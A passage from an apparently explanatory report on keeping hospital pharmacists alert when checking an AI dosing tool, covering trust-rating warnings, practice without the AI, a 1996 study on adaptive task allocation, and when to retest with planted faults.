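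This remedy might miss the first team. Their average trust rating was 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7 in both months, which corresponds to about 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and is too low to trigger a warning. The system would therefore have treated the average pharmacist the same as her catch rate fell. The system also needs a rating after every case, because the researchers could not reliably infer high or low trust from people's behaviour. A hospital could instead trigger the warnings after a pharmacist misses a planted fault, though nobody has tested this.

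The explanations in the AI's favour suit cases where the test finds that people reject good advice. They would be the wrong choice for the first team, which already accepts 95% of good advice.

### Using the AI less

The second team needs practice, which it could get by working without the AI on a random share of cases. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving people some tasks that an AI could do, so that they keep their skills. A refresher course would help too, but the skill could fade again if the team never used it.

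Breaks from automation may also improve checking. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people supervise an automated engine-status task. All groups were poor at detecting failures in the first 40 minutes. Some people then did the task by hand for ten minutes, either on a fixed schedule or only if they had been monitoring badly. Both methods improved their monitoring afterwards. The experiment lasted hours at most, so it doesn't show how often a pharmacist would need such a break over a year.

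If none of these remedies works, the hospital can have a second person check high-risk doses or stop using the AI for them.

### When to retest

We have little evidence about the best interval between tests, so the schedule here is a judgement. The hospital should retest after a substantial model update, a move to new kinds of patients or drugs, or a large change in workload, and whenever the AI's error rate crosses the break-even point in either direction. Otherwise, retesting every six months is a reasonable start, since the first team declined within that time.

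The hospital should test about one month after introducing a remedy and again at six months, because people may take a new step seriously at first and later click through it. Each test needs new faults.

A team singled out for a bad result will probably do somewhat better next time by luck alone, so the hospital should give the remedy to a random half of the pharmacists first. By the earlier calculation, detecting a difference between catch rates of 55% and 90% takes about 25 faults in each half, or two to three per pharmacist. If the half with the remedy catches more faults but also starts rejecting good advice, the hospital should limit the extra step to the riskiest doses and test again.
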